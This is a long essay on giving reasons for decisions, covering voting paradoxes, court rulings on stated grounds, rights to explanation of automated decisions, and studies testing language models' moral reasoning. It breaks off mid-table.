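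The commissioners agreed on more than this suggests. Comparing cases is a way of giving reasons. If they objected to a study of prisoners because the subjects, like those in some clearer case, could not freely refuse, they shared a reason for their verdict. They disagreed only about why the freedom to refuse matters.

The commission also published three principles in its Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. The National Academies' *Public Moral Discourse* describes the commission's recommendations as based on these principles, but people who worked on the report describe a looser connection. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who drafted it, told HHS that when he asked the staff director what the three principles meant, the director said he wasn't sure, and wasn't sure the commission knew either. Toulmin thought the commissioners had been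 too easily satisfied with the principles and had not properly considered how to balance them against one another.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named and defended this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). The judges he describes agree on a result and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, but not on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein described a second type in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), in which people agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, but not on what it requires. The commission seems to have reached both types. Its members agreed on particular recommendations and on three very general principles, but not on how to get from the principles to the recommendations.

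Sunstein thinks such agreements keep a divided society stable and allow people to show each other respect. A religious judge and a secular one can both rule that the police may not torture a suspect, and neither has to disown her beliefs. Nobody in authority tells the losing side that its whole view of life is mistaken. The idea is older than its name, and Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* opens its first lecture with Mill's observation that people who differ in their ultimate standard often agree about secondary ends.

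The usual objection to agreeing on a decision but not on the reasons for it is that the agreement gives no guidance in new cases. Suppose the members of a hospital committee all vote to give a kidney to a child rather than an adult. One thinks that the child has had less of a life so far, another that the child will gain more years, and a third that dialysis is especially harmful to someone who is still growing. In the next case, the child has another illness and will gain only three years from a transplant, while the adult will gain twenty. The first member still chooses the child, the second chooses the adult, and the third wants to know whether the child has stopped growing. If the committee recorded only that it chose a child over an adult, the record will not help them resolve this disagreement.

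Sunstein can partly answer the objection, because his judges do share a reason, though a modest one. If the members had agreed that dialysis does more harm to growing children, and had recorded that reason, they would have settled many later cases. A complete theory would settle more cases, but it might settle them badly. Toulmin mentioned stem cell research as a topic nobody on the commission had been in a position to understand, and a group that adopts a theory early commits itself on such questions. The objection still holds when modest reasons conflict, and the group then has to look for a deeper reason or take a vote.

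### When votes on the reasons contradict the vote on the verdict

Voting creates a separate problem. Suppose the hospital has a rule that A can have the kidney only if A's need is urgent and A is fit enough for the operation. The committee's three members, Ruth, Omar and Dev, all accept the rule.

| | Is A's need urgent? | Is A fit enough? | Should A have the kidney? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
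| **Omar** | Yes | No | No |
| **Dev** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

A gets the kidney if the members vote on the conditions and apply the rule, but not if they vote directly on the verdict, even though nobody has made a mistake in logic. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars, who noticed it first, call it the *doctrinal paradox*.

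In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, the political theorist Christian List estimates how often the dilemma might arise. If every combination of opinions is equally likely, it arises in 6 of the 64 combinations for a group of three, or about 9%, and the share approaches a quarter as the group grows. Real committee members read the same files and talk to one another, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

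Other voting methods also have this problem. In 2002, List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that no method can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions if it accepts any combination of consistent opinions, gives every member equal weight, applies the same voting rule to every question and always produces an answer. A group therefore has to give something up. It can vote only on the verdict, or vote on the conditions and deduce the verdict from them. It can talk until its members' opinions are more alike, or demand near-unanimity and leave some questions open.

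The main argument for voting on the conditions is that the group can then explain its decision. If Ruth, Omar and Dev vote on the verdict, and A asks what the majority thinks on each point, they will have to say that A's need is urgent, that A is fit enough, and that anyone who meets both conditions should have the kidney, but that A should not have it. List connects this with the demands that groups be able to give reasons for what they do and that their decisions be coherent across issues. People normally expect both of an individual.

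A committee that has voted on the verdict could still be honest with A by reporting that one member doubts A's fitness and another doubts the urgency. A would then know which two points to contest, but not what the committee as a whole thinks about either. Appeal judges do something similar when they publish separate opinions.

Voting on the conditions can also be more accurate than voting on the verdict. To adapt an example of List's, suppose that each member is right about each condition 65% of the time, that the judgements are independent, and that A meets both conditions. Each member then has only a 42% chance of judging that A meets both. A gets the kidney about 38% of the time if the three members vote on the verdict, and about 52% of the time if they vote on the conditions. A very large group would almost always give A the kidney if it voted on the conditions, and almost always refuse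 if it voted on the verdict. Voting on the verdict is more accurate only when A should be refused. If A met just one condition, the three members would correctly refuse about 87% of the time by voting on the verdict and 80% by voting on the conditions.

The advantage reverses when people can judge the whole better than the parts. List imagines experts who must decide whether a space shuttle is safe. If something is wrong, most of them can tell, but they disagree about which component is faulty. If they voted on each component separately, no component would have a majority against it, and the shuttle would fly. Three experienced doctors might likewise all sense that A would not survive surgery, while one suspects the heart, another the lungs and the third an infection. Their shared judgement that A is too ill is probably more reliable than any of their explanations.

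Voting on reasons can even defeat a unanimous verdict. In another of List's examples, legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, a third for scientific reasons, a third for religious ones and a third for economic ones. Each reason loses by two to one, so a legislature that acts only on reasons with majority support would leave the habitat unprotected. Toulmin's commissioners might have had the same problem if they had voted on Catholic and humanist principles.

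Members may also vote dishonestly. If the committee votes on the conditions, Omar can get the verdict he wants by denying that A's need is urgent, even though he believes it is. If it votes on the verdict, he gains nothing by lying about A's need. So a committee that votes on its reasons can explain its decisions more coherently, but a member who cares most about the outcome has more incentive to misstate his reasons.

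### What the committee owes to B

Toulmin, drawing on the legal historian Peter Stein, describes how the priests of the College of Pontiffs in early Rome settled disputes without citing a rule or giving reasons, and had no duty to do either. Toulmin thinks this worked because Rome was small, its citizens shared ideas about fairness, and they trusted the pontiffs. Rules became more important later because the growing city needed junior judges, whom people trusted less, law schools needed something they could teach, and the empire had to reconcile the customs of many peoples.

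If Toulmin is right, explicit rules partly replaced personal trust. Patient B is like a citizen of later Rome, because B does not know the committee members and may not share their values.

Many political philosophers think that people who hold power over others must be able to justify its use to them, an idea called *public justification*. John Rawls developed the best-known version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought people in a free society will always disagree about religion and what makes a life good, so on constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice they should rely on reasons that other citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably accept. List places Rawls between those who would keep all reasons private and those who would have the group decide on all of them, because Rawls admits political reasons to the public debate but excludes religious and metaphysical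 ones.

Rawls's idea applies fairly easily to hospital committees, though he was not writing about them. B can assess the claim that A is likely to die sooner, but if the members said that God prefers A, B would have to share their faith to assess that reason.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), extends the idea from politics to morality in general. Roughly, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. B could reasonably reject a principle that gives kidneys to the relatives of donors to the hospital. B could also object to a principle that puts urgent need first, but A would have a stronger objection to one that ignores it. This test requires that a good justification exists, not that anyone states it, so a committee that chose A without giving reasons might pass. Similarly, Scanlon holds that whether an act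 is permissible does not normally depend on the agent's own reasons.

In *The Right to Justification* (2012), Rainer Forst argues that everyone has a basic right to justifying reasons for the rules and institutions that govern them. The reasons must be reciprocal, so that nobody claims what she would refuse to others or assumes that they share her values. They must also be general, so that nobody affected is left out. For Forst, people are entitled to take part in the exchange of reasons, and a justification that nobody offers them does not respect that right.

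David Enoch, who also defends moral deference, rejects the demand for public justification altogether in "Against Public Reason" (2015). Real people disagree about almost everything, including justice, so hardly any law would survive if each of them had to accept its justification. Defenders of public justification therefore ask what *reasonable* people could accept. But a dissenter then learns only that a more reasonable version of herself would agree, and Enoch doubts that this shows much respect for her as she is. He also denies that people who act on controversial moral views are putting themselves above others, since they normally act on a view because they think it is true, not because it is theirs.

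This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a decision is legitimate only if everyone could accept the reasons for it. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that B should be told the reasons, even if B couldn't accept them. B might think that dependants should count for more than urgency and still use the letter to check whether the committee had the right test results. The law mostly enforces this weaker duty to give reasons.

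### Right decisions on the wrong grounds

Courts regularly review decisions that look right but rest on bad reasons, and their response depends on who made the decision. In *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), a tax case, the US Supreme Court restated the settled rule that an appeal court must uphold a lower court's decision if it is correct, even if the lower court relied on a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason. Under this rule, the governor whom Mansfield advised could have given his reasons with little risk.

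The same court treated a government agency differently in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought shares in it while it was reorganizing. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had to approve the reorganization, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders. It believed that earlier court decisions barred such purchases, though it did not accuse the managers of fraud. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not bar the purchases. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order on the basis of the agency's experience with reorganizations, but the Court would not consider this because the agency had not relied on that experience when it made the order. Under this ruling, courts must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave for it.

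The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time citing its experience. The managers, who had won the first case, lost the second when the Supreme Court upheld the SEC's decision in 1947.

The Court distinguished the case from *Gowran* by who had the authority to decide. An appeal court can answer a legal question itself, so sending the case back for a better argument would waste time. But Congress had given the SEC the power to make this kind of policy, so judges who supplied the policy reason would be taking a decision that belonged to the agency. The *Chenery* rule therefore protects the division of labour between courts and agencies, and any benefit the managers got from hearing the SEC's reasons was largely a side effect.

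Canada's Supreme Court gave more weight to the person affected by a decision in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false Canadian identities. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but there is an exception for the children of diplomats and other representatives or employees of a foreign government. An official decided that the exception covered the children of spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate. The Court found the decision unreasonable because the official had not addressed strong indications that the exception was meant only for people with diplomatic immunity.

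The Court held that where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker must use them to justify the outcome to the people it affects, even if the outcome is *justifiable* on other grounds. A court may not replace a flawed basis for the decision with a better one. The judges did not expect perfect reasons from every official, and they accepted that sending a case back has little point when only one outcome is possible. Some writers on AI, by contrast, argue that a machine's decision needs no explanation if it is justifiable.

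Suppose the committee records in its minutes that it chose A because of the family's donations, although A's need was greater. The decision would stand under the *Gowran* rule, but under the *Chenery* rule it would go back to the committee, which could choose A again on medical grounds. Unless the judges thought no other outcome was possible, it would probably go back under *Vavilov* too, because B would not yet have received a proper justification. None of these rules implies that B should get the kidney.

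Judges mostly work from the reasons on the record, so a committee that was swayed by donations but wrote about urgency in its minutes might pass all three tests. Courts sometimes look further, as the US Supreme Court did in 2019 when it blocked a plan to ask about citizenship in the national census. The Secretary of Commerce had said the answers would help to enforce voting rights law, but the evidence showed he had wanted the question long before anyone suggested that purpose, and the Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived. The Court could reach that conclusion because it had an unusually full record of internal documents, which is unlikely to exist in B's case.

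### What it costs to give reasons

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the verdict it supports. Someone who says that patient A should have the kidney because A's need is more urgent has given a reason that applies to every pair of patients whose needs differ in urgency. She commits herself, at least provisionally, to deciding the other cases in the same way.

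Schauer thinks this commitment makes giving reasons a burden. The decider has to think about cases that are not in front of her and that she knows very little about. If one of them turns out badly, she must either follow her own reason to a result she dislikes or explain why she is abandoning it. Giving reasons also takes time and invites argument. Schauer observes that legal decisions are often made without stated reasons. Juries return bare verdicts, the US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and trial judges rule on objections with a single word.

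Toulmin saw a case on television that shows what can happen when officials apply general rules without discretion. A disabled woman in the United States could not cover rent and food with her benefits, so she ran a telephone answering service from her bed. When the local Social Security office found out, it reduced her benefits and ordered her to repay some of the money. She later killed herself. The reporter concluded that there should be a rule to prevent such things, and Toulmin was struck that the reporter wanted another rule instead of officials who could bend the existing one.

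A committee can commit itself to less by giving a narrower reason, such as "A would probably die within months and B would not" instead of "medical need comes first". Sunstein's judges do this when they avoid abstractions. But a narrower reason makes it harder for B to predict how the committee will treat B next time, and a reason so narrow that it could apply only to A would hardly differ from the verdict.

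A duty to give reasons may also affect verdicts, as thinking about reasons did in the experiments that Kara-Yakoubian describes. A committee that has to write to every unsuccessful patient might favour considerations that are easy to explain in a letter, such as time on the waiting list, over a doctor's sense that a patient is getting worse. That would make its decisions easier to check, but not necessarily better.

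### Explaining automated decisions

An automated system can decide thousands of cases a day, and the people affected may have nobody to ask for reasons. European law gives them some rights to an explanation, and the EU's highest court interpreted the main one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian customer, identified in the judgment as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK used her rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to ask how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result.

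The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. The score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to a better explanation, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. She sued again, and the Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what information the firm had to give her.

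The Court held that people in CK's position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the firm could not just hand over a mathematical formula or a description of every step. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If her real assessment differed from the score she had received, the firm had to explain the difference. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law cannot automatically exclude disclosure when a trade secret is involved.

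The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that would justify the decision without describing how the system reached it. In this respect the GDPR requires more of the firm than *Gowran* requires of a lower court. It is less clear how CK could check what she was told. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed giving her the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could test the account's accuracy. The Court of Justice did not require all of this, so a customer who suspects that an explanation is false may have to rely on a regulator or a judge to check it.

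The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that a person or organization bases on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including credit-scoring systems. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

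Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, this right applied from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the wording and date of Article 86 unchanged, but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify the systems in the annex as high-risk. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

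Under another clause, which may matter for longer, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, a bank could keep an old scoring system unchanged and never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86, though it might still owe them one under the GDPR. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the amendments to the AI Act took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

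The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers a moral basis for such rights in "The Right to Explanation" (2022). She argues that people have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy*, her term for being able to represent their own interests to institutions that have power over them. For this they need to know an institution's rules in advance, so that they can plan, and how it applied those rules to them, so that they can challenge mistakes and unfairness.

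If the firm had marked CK down for a debt that belonged to someone else, she could have had the record corrected. If the problem was a short employment history, she could have applied again a year later. If it was her address, she could have argued that judging her by it was unfair. She could not tell from "equal weighting" which of these to do. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly, saying that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

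People may use explanations to manipulate the system. If a hospital announces that urgency decides who gets a kidney, some doctors may exaggerate their patients' need. This risk justifies verifying what doctors report, and perhaps withholding a few details, but it hardly justifies keeping patients from knowing that urgency counts.

Vredenburgh's argument is weaker when the person cannot use the explanation. If B is dying and the committee has made no mistake, a letter about urgency and expected years of life will not help B plan or appeal. Forst would say B is still entitled to it, and many people would agree. But when someone can still act, Vredenburgh's account explains better than Forst's why the details matter. In the study of AI-assisted court rulings, a general explanation of the system satisfied participants almost as well as a specific one. The same might have been true of CK, but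 a general explanation would not have told her which entry in her file to dispute.

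## Testing machines on moral reasons as well as answers

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to advise its committee. It could give the model a hundred old cases and count how often it picks the right patient, or also ask for the model's reasons and mark those. The choice matters mainly to the fifth question, because the hospital already knows the right answers to the old cases and wants to know how the model will judge new ones. It also bears on the third question, whether the model understands its answers or merely gets them right.

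### The moral Turing test

Philosophers were thinking about how to test a machine's morals before any machine could have taken such a test. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell it from a human in conversation. In "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted his idea into a *moral Turing test*, in which the conversation is about morality. The machine passes if the questioners identify it no more often than they would by guessing. One attraction of the test is that nobody has to settle which moral theory is correct before running it.

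Allen and his co-authors worried that a conversational test would give more weight to how well a machine articulates reasons than to how well it behaves. A Kantian might not mind, because Kant thought that an action's worth depends on the reasoning behind it. But most people also care what the machine does. Mill's colonial governor, who made good decisions but explained them badly, might have failed such a test.

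They therefore considered showing the questioners descriptions of what a person and a machine had actually done, without revealing which was which. This version is flawed because a machine that behaved much better than people would stand out and fail. In another version, the comparative moral Turing test, the questioners say which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if they do not choose it more often than the human. This test may be too easy to pass, because people often behave badly.

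In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) found some form of moral Turing test in 7 of 69 papers on the moral abilities of language models. In one of these, by Aharoni and colleagues, participants compared written justifications but did not see anyone's conduct. Language models are close to the opposite of Mill's governor because they explain themselves fluently whether or not they judge well. The original worry therefore applies to them with more force.

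### Marking the answers

The first large moral tests of language models left out reasons. ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, contains more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duty, virtue, utility and everyday morality. A model reads an example and predicts how people labelled it, for example as clearly wrong.

Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues put online in 2021 and described in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, was a system built on the same principle. They trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgements, and it answered users' questions with short verdicts. Its verdicts were that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save your child is okay, and killing a bear to please your child is wrong. Delphi may have learned that saving a child justifies things that pleasing a child does not, or it may have learned that people tend to approve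 of sentences containing "save your child", and the verdicts fit both explanations.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such systems to a machine that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The machine would repeat common mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. The paper also cites 2022 work on models that had outscored people on ethics datasets, in which researchers reversed the models' moral verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) mentions critics who think it is a category error to treat moral judgement as labelling, partly because labels hide reasonable disagreement about values.

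Researchers still test models mainly on their verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and mid-2025. All but one tested models on their verdicts, and about three-quarters compared those verdicts with a reference answer, usually from crowd workers or experts. Only 33 papers (48%) asked for justifications, and 27 (39%) assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether the justifications were the real basis of the verdicts.

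Snoswell and colleagues object to reference answers because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. Keswani and colleagues' participants split 12 to 8 over one pair of kidney patients, and it would be strange to mark a model wrong for siding with the eight. Snoswell and colleagues would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can give adequate reasons for them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This is a better standard for disputed cases. For clearer cases, such as A and B, the hospital can still reasonably insist on the right answer.

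### Performance and competence

In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, drew the distinction behind these complaints, between *moral performance* (producing morally appropriate outputs, on whatever basis) and *moral competence* (producing them because of the morally relevant considerations). According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the philosopher and co-author Joshua May, they think competence matters for decisions such as allocating organs because it is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

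In a hypothetical hospital, medical need should decide who gets each kidney, but the hospital's model has learned to choose whoever has waited longest. In 100 past cases, the patient who had waited longest was also the one in greatest need 95 times, so the model scores 95. The hospital then starts putting people on the waiting list earlier, before they are very ill. Now the longest wait and the greatest need coincide in only 60 cases out of 100, and the model's score falls to 60, although the model has not changed. A second model judges by need but errs at random in one case out of 20.

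| | Right in the old cases | Right in use | Right when waiting time and need conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that follows waiting time** | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| **Model that follows need, with random slips** | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The old cases cannot distinguish the two models, but a few cases in which the patient who has waited longest is not the one in greatest need would. These cases would still test verdicts, but they would show what the verdicts depend on because someone chose them for that purpose, as Hauser and colleagues did with Ned and Oscar. Asking the first model for its reasons might have revealed less, since it could have cited medical need every time.

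*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) calls a model that reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons "highly unreliable", especially in new or ambiguous situations. This is true of the model that follows waiting time, but only because waiting time can stop matching need. A model that followed something that always matched need would be as safe as one that followed need itself, like the shopkeeper in Arpaly's world where the profitable thing is always right. But the hospital would have to know in advance that the match would hold.

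Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence:

1. **The facsimile problem.** A model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without doing any. Models have read the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, so the researchers recommend new cases designed to catch imitation. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and an unusual tangle of family relationships. A model that had only learned how people talk about incest might condemn it because of the resemblance.
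2. **Moral multidimensionality.** Many considerations affect a verdict, and they interact. Deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the deception takes place on a Monday or a Tuesday. A test should change both kinds of detail and check that the verdict responds only to the first.
3. **Pluralism.** Moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, so no single answer sheet will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, which makes it hard to say whose competence a test has measured.

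Testing is also difficult because small changes in a question's format can have large effects on the answers. UAB Reporter mentions models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be.

A model's moral argument can be useful even if the model lacks moral competence because, as Galatolo and colleagues point out, an argument's validity does not depend on who produced it. If the committee members read the model's argument, check its facts against the files and find it sound, they have a good reason to follow it even if the model was only imitating an ethicist. Whether the model is competent or only imitating matters most when nobody checks its arguments, for instance because it handles thousands of cases a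 day or its users take its word.

### Burying the relevant facts

A typical test case makes a model's task easier than it looks, because its writer has already removed the irrelevant details and used words like "steal" and "betray" that point to what matters. Kilov and colleagues tested how much this helps models. They asked six language models and a group of ordinary people to work through each case in five steps: list the morally relevant features, say how important each is, explain why it matters, reach an overall judgement, and identify any missing information. Other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

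The first experiment used 12 cases from existing datasets, including Kohlberg's story of Heinz and the drug, and 590 judges. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five steps. GPT-4o did best and beat people on four. Its advantage was moderate, with judges estimated to prefer its list of relevant features to the human one about 58% of the time.

The second experiment used 12 new cases, which left out morally loaded language and included irrelevant details. It also added answers from professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model) did significantly worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant features. Claude did worst, with an expected win rate of about 41% against the human answers. Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how important the features were. None of the models differed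 significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in drawing a conclusion. The philosophers did no better than ordinary people at any of these tasks.

The irrelevant details may not have caused the decline. The second set of cases was also new, so the models could not have seen discussions of them, and most of the judges came from the UK instead of North America. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best human answer to each case but used each model's first answer, which gave the humans an advantage. The sample of 12 cases was also very small.

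A larger study by some of the same researchers, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), reached a more favourable result. The researchers had AI models generate 1,000 cases and asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of each. They asked again after adding irrelevant details, inserting an unrelated emotional or neutral story, or placing the case after somebody else's chat history. Software measured how similar the two lists were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Each model's average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored 0.57 to 0.69. The additions often changed how many features a model listed but apparently not what the features were about. A very small older model did much worse, so the measure can detect failure.

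The design needs no answer sheet because it checks only whether a model gives the same answer twice. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that produced the same vague list for every version of a case would get a perfect score, so they rely on earlier work to show that models do well on the clean cases. They also had to decide which details were irrelevant, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), the source of the inserted stories, warns that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. Even so, a thousand cases and eight current models are better evidence than a dozen cases and models from 2025. The earlier finding should no longer be treated as a general weakness of language models, at least for written cases.

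### Marking the reasoning

MoReBench, released by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to mark moral reasoning directly. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench*, present it as a way to tell coherent moral reasoning from surface compliance. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, each with a rubric written by experts in moral philosophy. A rubric typically has between 10 and 30 weighted criteria, such as whether the answer identifies everyone the decision affects. Another language model reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. An answer can earn a good mark whichever option it recommends, much as Kohlberg's interview scores did not depend on whether interviewees said Heinz should steal the drug.

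The best models scored only about 60% to 75%. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a literature review from Lazar's research group, reports that models averaged 77.5% on the criteria about avoiding harm but 41.5% on those about logical reasoning. It concludes that the models had learned to give inoffensive answers without the reasoning that should support them. *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted its score, and that models handled some moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, better than others.

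Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, dispute this pessimistic view. The models' essays had been marked against rubrics written by philosophers, and a good essay does not mention everything a rubric might list. No human had written an essay for the test, so nobody knows whether 70% is a poor mark or an excellent one. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too, and measured how much of each human rubric the model's own covered. The table shows some of their results for a sample of 100 dilemmas.

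| Model | Mark for its essays | Share of the human rubric that its own rubric covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models' rubrics with the philosophers' and counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. Many of the models' extra points were about good reasoning in general, such as separating facts from assumptions or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count these as moral considerations.

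Zhu and Lazar also criticised the human-written rubrics. The rubric writers were supposed to choose criteria that most good answers would meet, but many criteria combined two demands or fitted only one line of argument. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording for 44% of the criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the changes. When Zhu and Lazar marked the original essays again using the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

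So part of the apparent weakness did come from the marking. But the revised test hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, just below GPT-5.4 at 89.9% and above Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2%. Writing rubrics hardly separates them either. Llama 3.1 8B did better at it than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's essays scored 18 points lower. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of what is morally relevant. Both measures may also be too easy, since a long list of general points will cover much of what a philosopher wrote, and a more general criterion is easier to meet.

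### From listing considerations to weighing them

Suppose two models advise the committee, and both list urgency, expected years of life, waiting time and dependants. One recommends A, and the other recommends B because it gives more weight to B's three dependants than to A's much greater need. Their lists would get the same mark. In Ross's terms, a list can show knowledge of the basic duties but not the judgement needed when they conflict.

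Zhu and Lazar believe their results also show some ability to weigh considerations, since good essays bring the points together. They concede that rubrics cannot establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its weighing, which would require testing the argument's logic. This concession seems to weaken their claim more than they intend. Without such a test, a model may only state that one consideration matters more than another and then base its recommendation on something else.

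Some evidence suggests that a model's verdict can change while its list of relevant features stays the same. According to Zhu and Lazar, in the experiments with emotional distractor stories, an irrelevant story could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Kilov and Guyot's team inserted stories from the same set and found that the lists of relevant features hardly changed. The two studies used different models and measures, so they are only loosely comparable, but their results are what we would expect if models identify the same features each time and weigh them differently.

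MINT's review describes a similar, older result. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave fairly consistent answers within a questionnaire about abstract values and within another about concrete cases. However, the values they endorsed in the first explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements in the second, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Those models are long out of date, and people were not very consistent across the two questionnaires either.

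Weighing is easier to test by changing the amounts. If a model gives weight to the years of life that A would gain, raising them from five to ten to fifteen should never make it less likely to choose A over the same rival. Lazar describes such an experiment in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026). He and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each consisting of seven versions of a statement that differed only in the amount of something valuable or harmful. They asked models to choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times each, and checked whether the models chose a version more often as it improved. A model without the usual training in how to behave as an assistant scored 10% for coherence. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, although they could put the seven versions in the right order about 97% of the time.

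Those models could evidently identify the better version, but its advantage did not always affect their choice when they had to weigh it against something else. No list of considerations would have revealed this failure. Lazar now thinks that models reason well about single cases and that the difficult part is making their judgements fit together. He notes that current models can easily justify either side of a question, so a good argument about one case is weak evidence of how a model will judge the next. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) likewise proposes testing for structural conditions of competence before anyone decides which values a model should have. Coherence is not enough, however, since a model could consistently give far too much weight to dependants and still pass every ladder test.

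### Do better arguments bring better verdicts?

If reasoning well leads to judging well, developers could improve a model's verdicts by rewarding good arguments. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested this in October 2026 with a small model from the company's Gemma 4 family. The training worked as follows:

1. A larger model extracted moral conflicts from four classic works of literature. A logic program kept the 156 in which a character could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
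2. The small model received each dilemma five times, each time with an instruction to argue from a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics.
3. It wrote eight answers to each prompt.
4. It then compared every pair of answers, in both orders, and chose the better argued one. If its choice depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie.
5. The training made the model more likely to write the kind of answer that won these comparisons.

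The model judged arguments reasonably well. It compared 15,000 pairs that people had already rated, and its choices matched theirs in 78.5% of the pairs for which its decision was stable. The researchers then tested its moral judgement on material outside its training data.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
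| Quarrels in which it sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
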